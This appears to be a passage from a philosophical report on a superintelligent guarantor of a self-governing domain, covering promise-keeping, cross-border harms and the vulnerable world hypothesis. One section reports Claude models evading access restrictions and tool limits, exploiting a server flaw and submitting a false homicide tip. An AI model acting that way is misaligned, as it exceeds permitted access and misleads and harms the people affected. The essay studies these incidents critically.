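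Critics object that the best rule would have an exception for every case in which breaking it does more good, so following it would amount to act-utilitarianism. Hooker can answer that humans find complicated rules hard to learn, so at some point adding another exception does more harm than good. This answer fails for a superintelligence, which could easily learn a million exceptions. But the residents also have to understand the rule, or they can't rely on it or tell when the guardian has broken it. This gives a designer who cares about welfare a good reason to choose a short promise, but it gives the guardian a weaker reason to keep that promise when breaking it would save thousands of people and nobody would know.

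Liberman also suggests that outsiders, who are less biased than the promisor, could judge when breaking a promise was justified and sanction anyone who misjudged it. That could work well among humans, but nobody could impose the sanction on a superintelligence.

A designer might instead have the guardian count lost self-rule as a harm in itself. This improves on an appeal to trust in one respect, because even a secret intervention would count as a harm. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a superintelligence could include non-coercion among its aims, and could leave people some autonomy because they already exist rather than because they are the best thing it could create.

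A guardian that gives self-rule any finite weight will still override it when enough lives are at stake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it values a year of the domain's self-rule at 5,000 lives. It will tolerate 1,000 murders in a year, but it will take over the health service to save the 5,600 children and keep control for as long as the gap lasts. With a weight of 10,000, it would leave the health service alone but also ignore a massacre of 9,000 people. Philosophers also distinguish *promoting* a value, which means trying to bring about as much of it as possible, from *honouring* it in one's own conduct. A guardian that promotes self-rule could crush it in one domain to stop the spread of an idea that would end it in five others, though the residents of the first domain presumably wanted a guardian that honours it.

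Nozick's *side constraints* are meant to honour people in this way. They limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Nozick starts from the fact that people lead separate lives, so a gain to one person doesn't compensate another for a loss. Nozick writes that there is "no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others". If keeping the promise were a side constraint, the guardian would not weigh it against 1,200 lives or 500, and the drift in the trust example would not begin.

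But Nozick's constraints protect individuals, not the domain that the guarantee covers. Disarming a soldier who is about to shoot a prisoner violates none of the soldier's rights, so these constraints permit a rescue in case A unless the promise itself forbids it. They do forbid forcing medicine on an adult who refuses it. Whether the promise forbids a rescue depends on whom the guardian made it to. If it promised each resident separately, the people facing death could release it from its promise to them, and it is hard to see what claim the killers would still have to be left alone. If it promised the government, the government could insist that it not intervene.

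Nozick also left open whether constraints still hold when keeping them would cause a catastrophe. A designer could set a fixed level of harm at which they stop applying. This differs from the guardian's calculation because the level doesn't fall after each use, and it resembles the atrocity clause with a numerical threshold. Someone who takes this route is in effect defending a narrower position than the guardian.

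The remaining option is to build a guardian that can't revise its promise, whatever it concludes about welfare. By Kydland and Prescott's reasoning, a guardian that cares about welfare might want this constraint, since residents will prepare for disasters only if they believe it will stay out. The philosopher David Gauthier similarly argued that it can be rational to become the sort of agent who keeps agreements, provided that others can tell. Residents can't easily tell whether the guardian is that sort of agent, so they would have to rely on the people who built and tested it.

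Drafting mistakes in a permanent promise also can't be corrected. If the guardian still wants above all to increase welfare, it will look for ways to do so that the promise doesn't forbid. For example, it might keep every machine outside the border and still change the domain's government by adjusting the price of grain. A permanent promise is safer if the guardian has been trained to care about the promise's purpose as well as obey its wording, but such a guardian is much harder to build and check.

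### How current AI systems treat restrictions

Existing AI systems sometimes get around restrictions that obstruct a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models. Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one form was a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

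Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. In September, after investigating more serious cybersecurity incidents, it had named two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was sometimes willing to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

These incidents only partly resemble a guardian breaking its promise for the sake of welfare. Claude was trying to finish small jobs, and nothing in these cases suggests that it had weighed a promise against human lives. Most of the limits were also technical obstacles, not commitments that anyone had trained Claude to value, and we can't infer from a collection of incidents how often a system respects its limits. The incidents do give designers a reason to test whether a system follows a restriction that gets in its way, since good behaviour when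 nothing is at stake is poor evidence that it will. We can conclude very little from them about a superintelligence, which would be less likely to misunderstand a restriction but better at finding a way around it.

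## Where an internal harm becomes everyone's concern

If every preventable death is grounds for a superintelligence to intervene, it doesn't matter whether the harm stays inside the domain or spills over. Narrower positions depend on that distinction. Someone who would let the superintelligence stop a pathogen from escaping the domain, but not stop a massacre within it, has to explain why deaths outside the border call for action when deaths inside it don't.

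The usual explanation starts from consent. The neighbours in case C never agreed to bear the laboratory's risks and have no vote on its safety rules, and the guarantor has promised to protect them. Residents can vote, sue, protest or leave, so if they put up with a dangerous laboratory, that is at least some evidence that they think its vaccines are worth the danger.

Muldoon points out in *Local Diversity and Polycentric Democracy* that a group with 30 per cent of the votes may never get its way, rather than getting it 30 per cent of the time. Leaving is difficult too. Only about one in five Americans who want to move do so, and most of those are younger people who rent. Moving to another domain would presumably be harder than moving to another town. Departures can also hurt the people who stay. In Muldoon's example, rich towns outbid poor ones for good teachers, which leaves the poor towns'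 children with worse prospects.

### A smelter seven miles from the border

The leading case on harm that crosses a border concerned a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the United States. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. In 1935 Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage done before 1932, and the two governments set up a tribunal to deal with the rest.

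UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1952) records the tribunal's 1941 ruling that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another state's territory by fumes. This holds only if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Lawyers call the general principle the *no-harm rule*. Canada was responsible even though a private company ran the smelter, so by analogy a domain's government would be responsible for what its laboratories do.

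The rule doesn't entitle neighbours to complete safety. The tribunal described a Swiss case in which the canton of Soleure complained that a shooting range in the canton of Argovia endangered its territory. A federal court stopped the shooting, then allowed it to resume once Argovia had improved the range, although a little danger would remain. The court held that Soleure could demand no more precautions than Argovia would take at a range in its own interior. Under this standard, the neighbours in case C could insist that the laboratory take as much care with their lives as with the residents'. But a domain that was reckless with its own people could then be equally reckless with its neighbours, so the guarantor would also need a minimum standard.

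The tribunal also left the smelter open. Scientists spent more than two years tracking the fumes with balloons, aeroplanes and automatic recorders, and the tribunal then ordered lasting controls on how the smelter operated. A guarantor could impose safety conditions on a laboratory before considering closure. This approach worked at Trail because the damage had already happened and anyone with the right instrument could measure the gas, but a guarantor acting before a pathogen escapes would have no injury to prove.

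Later legal texts cover risks as well as injuries. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". According to a University of Auckland commentary, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, cited the Trail award in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the court held that states must take more care as harm becomes more likely or more serious, and may not disregard plausible signs of danger. This duty of *due diligence* requires reasonable precautions, and a state can fulfil it even if harm still occurs. On this approach, a small chance of disaster would entitle the neighbours to precautions, but not automatically to the laboratory's closure.

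### When refugees cross the border

In the spring of 1991 Iraqi forces crushed uprisings that had followed the Gulf War, and huge numbers of Kurds fled towards Turkey and Iran. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The UN Security Council (1991) recalled that article in Resolution 688 and reaffirmed Iraq's sovereignty. It then condemned the repression of Iraqi civilians, "the consequences of which threaten international peace and security in the region". It named two consequences, the flow of refugees and incursions across the border.

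The Council demanded that Iraq end the repression and insisted that it admit aid organisations immediately. Ten members voted in favour; Cuba, Yemen and Zimbabwe voted against, and China and India abstained. The resolution did not authorise force, but the United States, Britain and France cited it when they sent troops into northern Iraq.

This reasoning let governments that cared about sovereignty condemn the repression, but it would be a terrible rule for a guarantor. The guarantor could act if a government killed 100,000 people and drove 300,000 across the border, but would have to stay out if the government sealed the border and killed all 400,000, because there would be no refugees. The government in case A has already sealed its border. A neighbour could also affect whether the guarantor may act, by admitting refugees or turning them back.

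International law makes some atrocities everyone's concern more directly, through obligations *erga omnes*. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a body of international lawyers, defines these as obligations owed "to the international community as a whole". In 1970 the International Court of Justice gave the prohibitions of genocide and slavery as examples. A genocide therefore wrongs every state, even if no victim flees abroad and no neighbour suffers. A drafter who accepts this must also accept that harm can concern outsiders without spilling over to them, though that doesn't by itself give any state a right to invade.

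### 800,000 expected deaths and 100,000 certain ones

Suppose that an experiment inside the domain has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 800,000.

Meanwhile, the domain's government is certain to kill 100,000 residents without affecting anyone outside it. A guarantor that counts only harm to outsiders would stop the experiment but not the killings.

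Giving the massacre no weight at all is hard to defend, since a guarantor this powerful could stop both the massacre and the experiment. The experiment is eight times worse in expected deaths, but the massacre would be worse by that measure if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 80,000. The guarantor would still stop only the experiment. If the chance were one in a million, for example, the experiment's expected deaths would number 8,000, and the guarantor would still ignore the 100,000 deaths in the massacre.

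Other ways of comparing the two don't help. The experiment exposes each person to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, close to an American's annual risk of dying on the roads, whereas each victim of the massacre is sure to die. Philosophers who compare the strongest individual complaints, instead of adding complaints together, would probably put the massacre first. Others would put the experiment further ahead, because if everyone dies, there will be no later generations. None of these views implies that the massacre doesn't matter.

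The best defence of the spillover rule is that it divides responsibility and doesn't rank harms. A city's fire service may leave airport fires to the airport's own crew without thinking that passengers' lives matter less. Outsiders have no vote or police in the domain, so the guarantor is their only protection. Residents have their own institutions, which may decline if the guarantor does their work, so the guarantor has good reason to leave bad schools, dangerous roads and ordinary murders to them.

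In case A, though, the government that was supposed to protect the minority is killing it, so the minority depends on the guarantor as much as any neighbour does. The reason for protecting outsiders applies to these residents too. The defence therefore supports a rule against interfering in most internal harms, with an exception for people whose own institutions have turned on them.

Another defence is that it is easy to see when something crosses a border, so residents can tell whether the guarantor was entitled to act. This is true of an army or a cloud of sulphur dioxide, but not of a 1 in 10,000 risk, which is much harder to verify than 100,000 deaths.

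Even experts can get such chances wrong. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists considered whether its collisions might destroy the Earth. Physicist Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that the US government approved the experiments partly because of a safety study whose original discussion of risk was "gravely flawed", though its authors later revised it. Another study put the risk below 1 in 50 million. Kent points out that, with six billion people alive, this limit allowed for as many as 120 expected deaths.

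*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) describes the American judge Richard Posner's proposal for a federal board that could forbid research in fields such as nanotechnology if it posed an undue risk to human survival. If a guarantor had that power and forbade anything with more than 1,000 expected deaths, it would have to stop any experiment with more than a 1 in 8 million chance of killing everyone. Nobody can measure such a small chance for a new kind of experiment. So a guarantor allowed to act only on harm that spills outside the domain could stand aside during a massacre within it and yet supervise much of its science, if it thought a technological catastrophe was likely enough.

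### Harms that fit neither class

The International Law Commission covers only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which leaves out the spread of ideas. Suppose the group in case C keeps its pathogen locked up but publishes the recipe, and somebody in another domain follows it. The danger came from inside the group's domain even though the killer and the victims are outside it. A drafter could reasonably count detailed instructions for mass killing as spillover without counting sermons or political theories.

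A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* worried that one country might direct a superintelligence to disrupt another country's culture through persuasion. The night-watchman ASI could prevent this, but the reader thought that illegitimate influence would be harder to define than invasion, and that a slightly wrong definition might become permanent.

The distress of outsiders who know about a crime is also hard to classify. It is real and occurs outside the border, but if it counts as spillover, so does the distress of people who can't bear to think of their neighbours eating pork or marrying someone of the same sex. A group could then gain more power over its neighbours by becoming more easily upset. It also seems backwards to justify rescuing a minority by the distress its suffering causes foreigners, rather than by the suffering itself.

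In a related case from Neyman's proposal, the night-watchman would stop the United States from threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. That rule forbids people to use distress to coerce others, and the guarantor can enforce it without treating every offensive picture as an attack. Some outsiders also suffer more than distress. If a woman in the next domain has a son among the minority in case A, his murder harms her directly, and almost any large massacre will have victims with relatives abroad.

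A *digital mind* is a computer program that has experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds are possible. If they are, a company inside the domain might run ten million of them and make them suffer. No one would flee across the border and no neighbour would be in danger, so a guarantor that may act only on harm that spills over the border would do nothing. But the argument for leaving internal harm to insiders hardly applies here, because these minds have no vote and can't leave the computers they run on, which the company owns.

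It isn't clear what leaving a domain would mean for a digital mind. If the guarantor sends a copy of the mind to a safe computer abroad, the original is still suffering at home. To free the original, the guarantor would have to move it and make sure that the company running it had kept no copy running. The company might also copy the mind of a politician who lives in another domain. The copy would be harmed inside the domain and would remember having the politician's life, while the politician stayed unhurt outside.

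Delay is a further difficulty. If a digital mind runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, it lives through a year in less than nine hours. If a human panel took two days to decide whether to authorise a rescue, each victim would experience more than five years of suffering.

A guarantor that looked for suffering programs would have to inspect computers throughout the domain, and it might mistake a program that only imitates pain for one that feels it. These are reasons to start with large data centres and require good evidence. But if the victims could outnumber the human residents, it seems reckless to ignore them just because they are inside the border.

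### Consent and the ability to leave

A guarantor could ask directly about the things that make the border seem important: whether the people in danger agreed to the risk, and whether they can get away. These tests give different results in the three cases:

| When the guarantor acts | Case A: massacre | Case B: rival superintelligence | Case C: pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm may cross the border | Stays out while the border is sealed | Acts | Acts if the risk is serious enough |
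| People in danger did not agree | Acts | Acts, even if most residents voted for the work | Acts for the neighbours, and for residents who did not accept the risk |
| People in danger cannot leave | Acts until they can leave | Acts, because nowhere is safe | May only have to warn people and help them move |

The consent test works well in case A, because the minority didn't agree to die. In case B, even if six million of the ten million residents voted to allow the training run, the other four million and everyone outside would not have agreed to it. But taken literally, the test would let the guarantor block almost any law, since most laws harm somebody who voted against them. A drafter could limit the test to grave harms such as death, torture and enslavement.

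Residents who have no free choice about leaving a domain do not consent to its risks by staying. David Hume made a similar point in 1748, arguing that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day has no free choice about leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while he slept and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

People's ability to leave is easier to observe than their consent, but using it as the test can put the burden on the wrong people. In case C, the neighbours could move away from the laboratory, but they shouldn't have to give up their homes because someone wants to study a pathogen. In case A, the government could pass the test by opening the border and driving the minority out. So the chance to leave should excuse a community's treatment of its members only if they joined freely and can afford to go, and it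 never excuses killing those who stay.

Together, these tests are fairer than using the border as the dividing line, and they cover digital minds as well as people. But they require the guarantor to know much more about residents' lives, including what they understood when they agreed and what they would lose by leaving. A manufacturer could also build digital minds that agree to anything. For most harms, the guarantor should probably keep to the border and accept some unfairness, but for the gravest ones it should ask whether the victims had any real chance to refuse or escape.

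## How dangerous is freely developed technology? The vulnerable world hypothesis

A guarantor that mostly keeps to the domain's border still has to decide what to do about inventions that could kill people on both sides of it. If such inventions are rare and hard to make, it can monitor a few laboratories and leave everyone else alone. If a student could make one at home, it may have to monitor every home. How much self-rule a domain can safely have therefore depends partly on which of these inventions are possible and how hard they are to make, which nobody knows.

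Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not careful policy.

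### Easy nukes

The main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb.

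Szilard would have wanted to stop other physicists from making the same discovery, but he couldn't have persuaded them to keep quiet without telling them why. The government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. The government could also have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, while police raid private homes and may execute anyone who owns banned materials.

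Physics happened to rule this out, though nobody in 1933 could have known that it would. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, so energy isn't what makes nuclear weapons expensive. We are safer than that figure suggests because nobody knows an easy way to make the plutonium.

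### What the hypothesis says

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

- *Limited preventive policing.* States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
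- *Limited global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, particularly when their vital security is at stake.
- *Diverse motives.* Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks losses on this scale could justify drastic preventive measures.

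He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

A protected domain would have only partly left the default condition. The guarantor provides something like global governance, since it can stop domains from attacking or poisoning one another. But if it keeps its promise not to interfere, the domain has to do its own preventive policing. The residents' motives are also presumably as varied as those of people anywhere else.

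### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What a guarantor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Easy nukes | Watch people inside the domain, or rely on its police |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon | A safe nuclear first strike | Stop the attack from outside |
| 2b | Very many people gain from acts that each do slight damage | A much worse global warming | Set a limit for each domain and let it decide how to meet it |
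| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Warn people before they try it |

In type 1, a weapon that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction. But if the same team could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, he thinks somebody would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. He calls this "moderately easy bio-doom", and it is the worst version of case C.

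Bostrom's example of type 2a comes from the Cold War, when missile submarines made a surprise attack much less tempting because the victim could still retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have struck first for fear that the other would. For type 2b, Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, in which ordinary driving and farming would have warmed the world by 15 or 20 degrees.

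Scientists can also make mistakes. During the Second World War, American physicists correctly calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 their successors expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. It was lucky that the earlier calculation did not contain such a mistake, which could have been catastrophic.

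A guarantor can deal with most type 2a and 2b vulnerabilities without entering the domain. A warning may be enough for type 0, because the experimenters don't want a disaster either. Type 1 gives the strongest reason to break a promise not to interfere, because the people who threaten everyone else live inside the domain and a warning won't stop them.

### Four ways to make a vulnerable world safe

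Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He finds the first two weak.

Stopping all invention would be so harmful that Bostrom would count it as an existential catastrophe. It makes sense to give up a few especially dangerous technologies and to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. But these measures mostly gain time, and they don't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection.

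Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the type 1 risk if one destructive person were enough to devastate civilisation. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so halving the number of people willing to use it would save civilisation in only a narrow range of cases.

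Bostrom thinks that policing and governance together could stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue developing technology. But both would have to reach everywhere. If one release of a germ could kill billions, every state would need the means to prevent it. He compares a state that refused such measures on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. This comparison is awkward for a non-interference guarantee, which is meant to let a domain refuse them.

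### The High-tech Panopticon

To show how intensive the policing might be, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If anything looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both humans and AI supervise the officers.

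If the cost of surveillance fell to about $140 per person a year, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1 per cent of its output. Monitoring our domain of ten million people would cost $1.4 billion a year. Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime, so money may not be the main obstacle.

Bostrom says "almost nothing" about the potential downsides of surveillance because he considers them well known. He mentions that it could protect despots from rebellion, help majorities suppress unpopular beliefs, and make people bland and guarded. He treats the possibility of a vulnerable world as one reason for surveillance and does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against.

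Bostrom argues that waiting for a black ball to appear before building such a system could be too late, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days in advance. He suggests that states could build it early and leave most of it switched off, though he admits that this would make it easier for a future tyrant to take control. The case for building early is weaker if a superintelligence acts as guarantor, because it could presumably set up surveillance much faster than a government could. A domain might therefore do without surveillance until there was a specific threat to watch for.

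### Ten plotters

Suppose that one person in a million would destroy everything if they could. Bostrom finds it plausible that the share of people whom no punishment would deter is even higher. A domain of ten million would then contain ten such people. If the police stop each of them with 99 per cent reliability, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. A world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people, and at least one would almost certainly succeed. To keep the world's risk to 10 per cent, the police could miss no more than about one in 76,000 of them.

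The domain's small size makes it much safer, but new plotters keep growing up. If each generation has ten, a hundred will have lived after ten generations, and the chance that at least one has succeeded is 63 per cent.

The police will also arrest people who have done nothing. Bostrom expects that after easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With ten plotters in the domain, this would mean 1,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that limit, the system could wrongly accuse at most one resident in 10,000. If it wrongly accused one in 1,000, it would imprison 10,000 innocent people to catch the same ten plotters.

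These figures assume that every plotter can carry out the plot, which probably overstates the danger. They also assume that the police catch plotters independently of one another, but if the police have overlooked a method, they may miss everyone who uses it.

### If the guarantor can shield outsiders

Suppose that the world's eight billion people are divided into 800 domains of ten million, each with ten plotters and equally good police. If a single successful plot would kill everyone on Earth, humanity will almost certainly die out. But if the guarantor can confine each disaster to the domain where it starts, on average about 76 domains will be destroyed and the rest will survive.

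That would still mean about 760 million deaths, but this is less than 10 per cent of the population and so below Bostrom's threshold for deaths. On these assumptions, a good enough shield could prevent the devastation of civilisation without putting a camera inside any domain.

It would also remove much of the case for imposing surveillance to protect outsiders. The residents would still have a 10 per cent chance of losing their own domain, and might well choose the cameras. Since they would bear most of the risk, they would have a better claim to decide than if their neighbours' lives were also at stake. The guarantor could offer to help with the monitoring and let each domain accept or refuse, although not everyone at risk would have agreed to their domain's decision.

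There may be no defence against some dangers. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that if people settled other stars, the settlements could not be entirely self-governing, even if each could easily defend itself against invasion. A reckless settlement might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all particles inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light. A cruel one might create suffering on an astronomical scale, and its neighbours would be unable to intervene.

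Forethought considers it a "statistical inevitability" that some settlements will go wrong if there are enough of them. If there were a million settlements and each had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the rest, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63 per cent. Nobody knows whether anyone could cause vacuum decay, though, and Forethought hopes that it is physically impossible.

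Forethought proposes putting a superintelligence on every ship that leaves the Solar System. This nightwatchman would enforce a short list of prohibitions, such as bans on destroying the universe, creating astronomical suffering and taking resources that belong to others. It might have to monitor every large industrial facility, but it would otherwise let the settlers govern themselves. Forethought accepts that the rules could be bad and hard to change, that a bug shared by all the nightwatchmen could endanger every settlement, and that some people would value a future under surveillance less. It would probably oppose the proposal without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the listed prohibitions. People drafting an agreement for a protected domain could reasonably demand the same guarantee.

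### Is the world vulnerable?

Critics of the hypothesis point out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Some terrorists have other goals and might bargain to achieve them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer, and probably less competent and less well connected. For decades, people have also had the means to do terrible things and have mostly not used them.

This is fairly good evidence about the present. But Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. The hypothesis also concerns future technologies that would require less skill. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger of superintelligence is that it will give people power and lower the barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI escapes control. If every resident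 has a very capable AI assistant, the incompetence of would-be destroyers will protect the domain much less.

Critics also say that people will invent defences, such as vaccines against new germs. But discovering a germ and its vaccine in the same year may not help much, because the germ may need only one release, while the vaccine has to reach most of the population.

Nielsen describes an opposing view, the Friendly World Hypothesis. On this view, people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world remains semi-anarchic. Nielsen assumed something like this for most of his life, and thinks many people still assume it without argument. He doubts that anyone can test either hypothesis in the usual way, since refuting the friendly one could mean inventing a cheap device that wipes us out.

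Nielsen also describes a vulnerable planet whose inhabitants suspect nothing. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, so they have hardly ever seen one. Its sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. One day a chemist makes a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium catches fire and keeps burning by taking oxygen from the carbon dioxide, so the fire spreads across the sand. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilisation could believe it is safe only because it does not know about a danger.

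In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom in the same journal, Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies and the connections between them, so that people can avoid the dangerous ones. He compares this to car repair, which looks hopeless to most drivers but is routine for a mechanic who knows how the parts work together. The comparison seems too hopeful, because mechanics have seen many broken cars, while nobody has seen a black ball. The map could also help people who want to cause harm, and Szilard had a similar problem when he tried to keep his discovery secret.

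A superintelligence could probably draw a much better map of dangerous technologies and keep it secret. It could then forbid a few activities instead of watching all of them. But if it couldn't safely explain a prohibition, residents would have as much trouble judging its motives as they would if it banned rivals.

### When surveillance creates the danger

Ćirković also warns that surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to stop if it gradually leads to totalitarianism. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy the world. His example is Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. His evidence is this novel and scholarship on totalitarian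 movements, so we don't know how large the effect would be.

The effect could cancel a large improvement in policing. Suppose that freedom tags raise the chance of stopping each plotter from 99 to 99.9 per cent, but also increase the number of plotters in the domain from ten to a hundred. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent in both cases. The tags would have made the domain no safer, even though 99.999 per cent of residents were still harmless.

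By the same arithmetic, changing people's motives looks more useful than Bostrom suggests. His estimate of a 5 or 10 per cent improvement seems to apply to a world with little effective policing. If the police already stop 99 per cent of plotters, reducing the number of plotters from ten to five cuts the domain's risk from about 10 per cent to about 5. A small domain with good police therefore has a lot to gain from treating its citizens well.

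Even surveillance that nobody abuses may stop people from trying out strange ideas, because they often need some privacy to develop an idea before they can defend it in public. This loss of privacy is especially serious for a protected domain, which exists so that humans can work out their own way of life. Critics also worry that people would neglect other precautions if they relied on a single system.

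### Watching less

Nielsen would like to see "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves people at least as free as they are now. He doesn't have a design, but he is encouraged because there are obvious improvements to try, since most past systems had little outside oversight. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the system's operation, and showing each official only the information they need.

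Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, distinguish three styles of monitoring:

- Authorities watch everyone from above, which tends to lead to abuse.
- Citizens also watch the authorities, which restrains abuse but destroys privacy.
- A decentralised network of automatic monitors reveals nothing to any human unless someone crosses a tripwire that people agreed on in advance.

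The automatic network avoids both problems but is difficult to build. An early attempt was ThinThread, a programme that William Binney started at the US National Security Agency. It kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect them with serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and eventually used a similar system without these protections. A domain that adopted tripwires would need some way to stop a later government from removing their protections.

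Peterson and colleagues would also have the monitors watch one another and act against any that malfunctioned. That could work well among roughly equal machines, but it would be less reassuring with a superintelligent guarantor, which could probably access whatever the monitors had recorded. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes a global "AI police" that relies on AI below the level of superintelligence. This avoids having to trust a superintelligence, but the most likely operator would be the secret service of a nuclear superpower, which few people in other countries would prefer.

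Neyman hopes that surveillance can be minimally intrusive, partly because he guesses in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* that watching for bioterrorism is "ultimately not that hard". He doesn't say how the system would do it. Peterson and colleagues are much less hopeful. Satellites can observe much of the activity behind a nuclear weapon, whereas a few people in a small laboratory can make a biological one. They think preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state, and point out that the illegal drug trade survives despite decades of policing.

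These views may be compatible, because a superintelligence could notice patterns that human police would miss. Bostrom also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for everybody, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. As long as plotters depended on those companies, the guarantor could monitor the orders instead of people's homes.

### Attack and defence in computer security

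The domain needs less surveillance if people can defend themselves well against new weapons. Computer security offers some evidence about whether they can, because AI made both attack and defence much cheaper in 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network without human help in every completed run. The network's designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, failed every time. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on a much weaker network only in April, and AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

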